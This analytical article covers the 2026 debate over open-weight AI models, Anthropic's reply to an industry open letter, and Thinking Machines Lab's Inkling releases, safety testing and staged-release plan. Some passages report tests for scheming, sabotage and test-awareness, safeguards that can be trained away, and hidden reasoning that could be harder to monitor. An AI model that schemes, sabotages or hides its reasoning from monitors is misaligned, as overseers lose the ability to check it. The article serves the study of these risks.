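These disagreements became urgent when Kimi K3 appeared and American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft organised the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July, which Willison (2026) reads in *Open letters about AI development* as an attempt to prevent such restrictions. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. Thinking Machines Lab was not among them, although it had just released an open-weight model. The lab takes a more cautious position than the letter, writing that releasing weights "indiscriminately" is not safe.

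The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose banning them. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models. They also warn that criminals can break into or misuse closed models, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, replied three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that open-weight models widen access and give customers more control. He rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon,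 while defending against it would take years at best.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft rents out computers to run them on, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to want independent evidence.

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military domination or repression. This fear has little to do with open weights. He points out that such a government could train the most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its own army and security services. He wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop companies from copying American models' abilities by training on their outputs on an industrial scale, and neither remedy requires a rule against publishing weights.

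His second concern is cyberattacks and biological attacks, for which he does think open weights may be riskier, because developers can barely monitor or restrict their use and can't withdraw them. He writes that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

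The letter's argument about defenders is sound but incomplete, because early access of the kind Anthropic arranged for Mythos Preview also gives defenders the model, without giving it to everyone else. Early access can't reach every small hospital or volunteer software project, though, and those are often the slowest to patch. Published weights do reach them, if they have the staff and computers to use the model.

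Mandatory testing is closer to a ban than Amodei's wording suggests. A closed model that fails can still be sold with stricter monitoring, but an open one has to be safe even after strangers have removed its safeguards. According to Astral Codex Ten, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, the best of them might fail the tests. Amodei also acknowledges that testing would be effective only if it were global and even the Chinese government took part. Without China, American developers might withhold models that fail while anyone could download equally dangerous Chinese ones, which would strengthen the marginal-risk argument for releasing the American models too.

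## How did Chintala's own lab decide that a model was safe to release?

Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of its first open model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, six months after Chintala became its chief technology officer. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the model has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token. It accepts text, images and audio and produces text. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets companies of any size sell products built on the model without asking the lab.

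In its launch post, *Inkling* (2026), Thinking Machines admitted that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommended it as a base for customisation. Inkling-Small followed on 30 July with 276 billion weights, 12 billion of them active. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that it scored slightly higher than Inkling at fixing bugs in real software (80.2% against 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified) but much lower at recalling facts (20.6% against 43.9% on SimpleQA Verified).

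According to Latent Space (2026), Chintala posted on launch day that Inkling was the lab's "first general model" and pointed to its open weights, its size, its handling of images and sound, and where people could get it. He and his colleagues also stressed that it was a starting point for later models. All of this concerns the product, so the lab's own documents are better evidence of how it weighed the risks.

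### Three kinds of test

The lab's staff first tested the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could apply it. They also gave the models ordinary harmful requests, some while the models were using tools. A third set of tests paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Thinking Machines reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models.

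Four outside organisations then got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable people, including users at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell a test from real use. According to the lab, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and no safeguards that were meaningfully weaker than those models'.

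Having safeguards no weaker than other open models' is easy, because some of those are very weak. On FORTRESS, a set of prompts seeking help with attacks and serious crimes, Inkling scored 78.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0%. Inkling scored highest of the six open models compared on the lab's model card. The closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%, but on harmless versions of the prompts it scored 55.1%, compared with Inkling's 95.9%.

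People who download the weights can train the refusals away, so the lab also tested versions of both models that no longer refused. These versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. From all three kinds of test, Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling would probably not make misuse materially more dangerous than other downloadable models had already made it.

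This last test matters most for the decision, but neither model card includes figures for it or for the weapons and hacking tests in general. Outsiders can run their own tests now that they have the weights, but if they find something alarming, the lab can't withdraw the model. Someone with no connection to the lab already keeps a mirror of *Inkling* on Hugging Face and adds no restrictions to the original licence.

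### A baseline that moves

There is a good argument for comparing Inkling with models people can already download. If an attacker can get a stronger model for free, withholding a weaker one does little to stop the attacker and deprives everyone else of it. Stronger models were available. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling scored 63.8%. The benchmark tests general skill, so it supports the lab's claim about hacking better than its claim about biology.

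But small increases add up when every developer uses the same standard, and only a fixed limit would catch them. In an invented example, the best open model can guide a beginner through 10% of the steps of a dangerous procedure, and developers regard a rise of four percentage points as immaterial. The next two models reach 14% and 18%, and the tenth new model reaches 50%. A fixed limit of 25% would have stopped the fourth new model, at 26%.

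The baseline also never falls, because nobody can withdraw models that have already been released. The least careful developer can raise it for everyone, since later models look harmless compared with a reckless release.

None of this shows that Inkling was dangerous. If its abilities were at or below those of existing models, the lab did not raise the baseline. The lab accepts that such a model can still add some risk by making the same abilities easier to use. It calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its accessibility or the ease of customising it would help someone do harm.

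That is only a partial answer, because the lab also judged these features against existing open models. A complete answer would include a limit that doesn't depend on what other developers do, and the lab has not named one. It does say that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

That may happen soon. On 5 November the lab introduced Inkling 2 Small, with 594 billion weights. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 points on an index of general ability, compared with 13 for the 14-week-old Inkling-Small. Some of the gain comes from the new model writing about four times as much text per task. Artificial Analysis ranked it above every open-weight model from outside China, provided the lab published the weights. Chinese models still ranked higher, so the lab could keep passing its own test as long as Chinese companies kept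 publishing stronger models.

### Release in stages

The lab set out its general approach on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, after it had published both models. The post rejects indiscriminate release and asks two things: whether the model is safe, and whether society has the defences to cope with it. At each point the lab wants to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A typical release would widen access like this:

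1. A limited group, such as people who defend computer systems, gets API access and uses it to find and repair weaknesses.
2. The public gets API access, which the lab monitors for misuse.
3. Users fine-tune the model on the lab's computers, while the weights stay there.
4. Anyone can download the weights.

The lab may reorder or skip steps. It might let vetted defenders fine-tune a model before the public gets any access, or never publish the weights.

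The most distinctive step is hosted fine-tuning, in which users supply their own data and training methods and can change the model far more than they could with a prompt. The lab acknowledges that this allows worse misuse than ordinary API access, but it keeps the control over customers that it would lose if they could download the model.

The lab already sells this service under the name Tinker, so the middle step of its safety plan is also a company product. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) dates the general launch to 12 December 2025 and reports that the company had raised $2 billion that June from investors including Nvidia. Releasing free weights can advertise Tinker, since people who like Inkling may pay to adapt it there. Holding weights back also helps Tinker by making it the only place to fine-tune the model. The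 lab could profit from either choice, which is a reason to want its criteria in writing before its next release decision.

The post does not specify what evidence would justify moving to the next step, what would halt a release, or how to measure whether society is ready, though it promises a fuller framework on these points. Other supporters of gradual release want the conditions to depend on a model's capability. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more advanced models and suggest that the weights of some future ones might not be public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also argues for a tiered approach and criticises treating openness as a goal in itself when nobody has established how to do it safely.

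Mira Murati, the lab's chief executive, was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). OpenAI staged the release, publishing larger and larger versions over the following nine months and ending with the full model. It did not release the weights of its later flagship models. Axios points out that Inkling's release doesn't commit Thinking Machines to opening its other models.

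The lab applied its plan to Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) cites the July post and explains that the model would start on Tinker with closed weights. The lab intended to publish the weights under Apache 2.0 the following week, after outside safety testing ended. Until then, customers could fine-tune the model but not download their modified versions.

A week may be long enough to finish tests already under way, but it is far too short for defenders to use the model to find weaknesses, fix them and get everyone to install the fixes. The lab also announced its timetable before the testers had finished, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that evidence should decide each step. It could still have called off the release if the testers had found something serious.

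### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The lab hopes to avoid some of this dilemma by training models that are generally capable but lack particular dangerous knowledge. It argues that much of biology consists of specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, that a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. A developer could remove those documents before training. Anyone who then stripped away the model's refusals would recover much less.

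The lab cites *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text that might help with biological weapons. The models trained on the filtered data did worse on tests of such knowledge and about as well as the others on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

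This is a much better result than Che and colleagues got with methods for removing knowledge from a finished model. But Inkling has about 141 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and the lab concedes that a more capable model might infer what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Inkling is good at searching the web, so it could find some of the information missing from its training data.

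Filtering looks less promising against cyberattacks. Finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix, and developers want their models to be good programmers. The lab claims only that some dangerous abilities depend on specialised training data. It isn't clear how much the lab filtered Inkling's training data for safety, since the model card lists safety only as one possible purpose of filtering.

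### What it takes to run Inkling

We can check Chintala's argument about access by calculating how much memory Inkling needs. Its 975 billion weights take up 1.95 terabytes at 16 bits each, or about 0.49 terabytes at four bits. Running the model takes more memory because the computer also has to hold intermediate results and the text it is processing, and the compressed versions usually keep some weights at higher precision.

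| Model | Weights | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Memory the lab specifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 billion | 1,950 GB | 488 GB | 2,000 GB, or 600 GB compressed |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 552 GB | 138 GB | 600 GB, or 180 GB compressed |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 53 GB | 13 GB | about 20 GB, compressed |

The lab specifies 16 Nvidia H200 data-centre chips or eight of the newer B300s for the full version of Inkling. The compressed version still needs four B300s. Chintala's student in India can download Inkling with a large enough disk, but can't realistically run it at home.

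Outsiders have shrunk the models further. According to Latent Space, the start-up Unsloth compressed Inkling to 270 gigabytes, which reduced its accuracy on one measure by about a quarter. a-fi offers a 163-gigabyte version of Inkling-Small in *Inkling Small MXFP4*. Both are still too big for an ordinary laptop.

The student could also pay to use Inkling through an API. At launch, Tinker's price for shorter conversations was $4.68 per million tokens the model writes, and less for tokens it reads. Inkling wrote about 25,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, which would cost about 12 cents, plus the charge for reading. That is cheap, but Chintala's point was that this student can't pay anything.

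The small model that the lab released on 20 November fits his argument much better, because people can run it on a good laptop. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes researchers using it offline during a flight, on a MacBook Pro with 48 gigabytes of memory, where it built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. On DeepSWE, a programming test, it solved 48.2% of the tasks, about two-thirds of the 72.1% that Inkling 2 Small solved. However, many students don't have a laptop like the one the researchers used.

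### The lab's position and Chintala's

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* is the lab's statement and does not mention Chintala. He may well have influenced it as chief technology officer, but it isn't evidence that he has changed his mind. When he spoke to Latent Space in March 2024, no model could yet find thousands of unknown software flaws, so he could have favoured open release then and more caution now without contradicting himself.

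Chintala and the lab hold similar positions on power. Chintala objected to two or three providers deciding what everyone may do with AI, and the lab warns that expertise could become concentrated in a few companies. Both want people outside those companies to shape AI's behaviour, but Chintala proposed pooling everybody's ratings to improve shared models, while the lab would rather people adapt their own models.

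Chintala's case for open weights and his lab's release plan differ more on access and trust. Chintala wanted the technology to reach people who have no money and no connections. Under the lab's plan, vetted defenders and researchers get access first, then users of the API, and people who need free weights come last. Until the weights are released, the lab decides who gets access and can revoke it, which is the kind of control Chintala said was hard to trust. The delay matters little if it lasts a week, but the lab reserves the right never to publish a model.

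Chintala and his lab differ most over misuse. He largely attributed disagreements about safety to upbringing, while the lab measures safety and accepts that the results could count against releasing a model. The lab's approach is a clear improvement because, unlike a theory about upbringing, a test can show that a particular model is too dangerous.

The lab also claims that open weights make a developer's choices "inspectable and revisable", much as Chintala argued that openness keeps researchers honest. Inkling's training data is an exception. Willison quotes the lab's account of its sources, which mentions little beyond the open internet, public repositories and third parties, so nobody can use it to check what the model learned or what the lab filtered out.

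Inkling 2 Mini is a better example of what outsiders can inspect. It runs its middle layers three times for every token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down, which could make it harder to monitor. The lab measured the effect on a research version in which the number of passes can vary. Without written reasoning, the model could handle tasks of about 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. With more passes, its written reasoning became shorter but stayed readable, and the model was no more prone to sabotage in the lab's tests. The lab also published the research version's weights, so others can check these findings.
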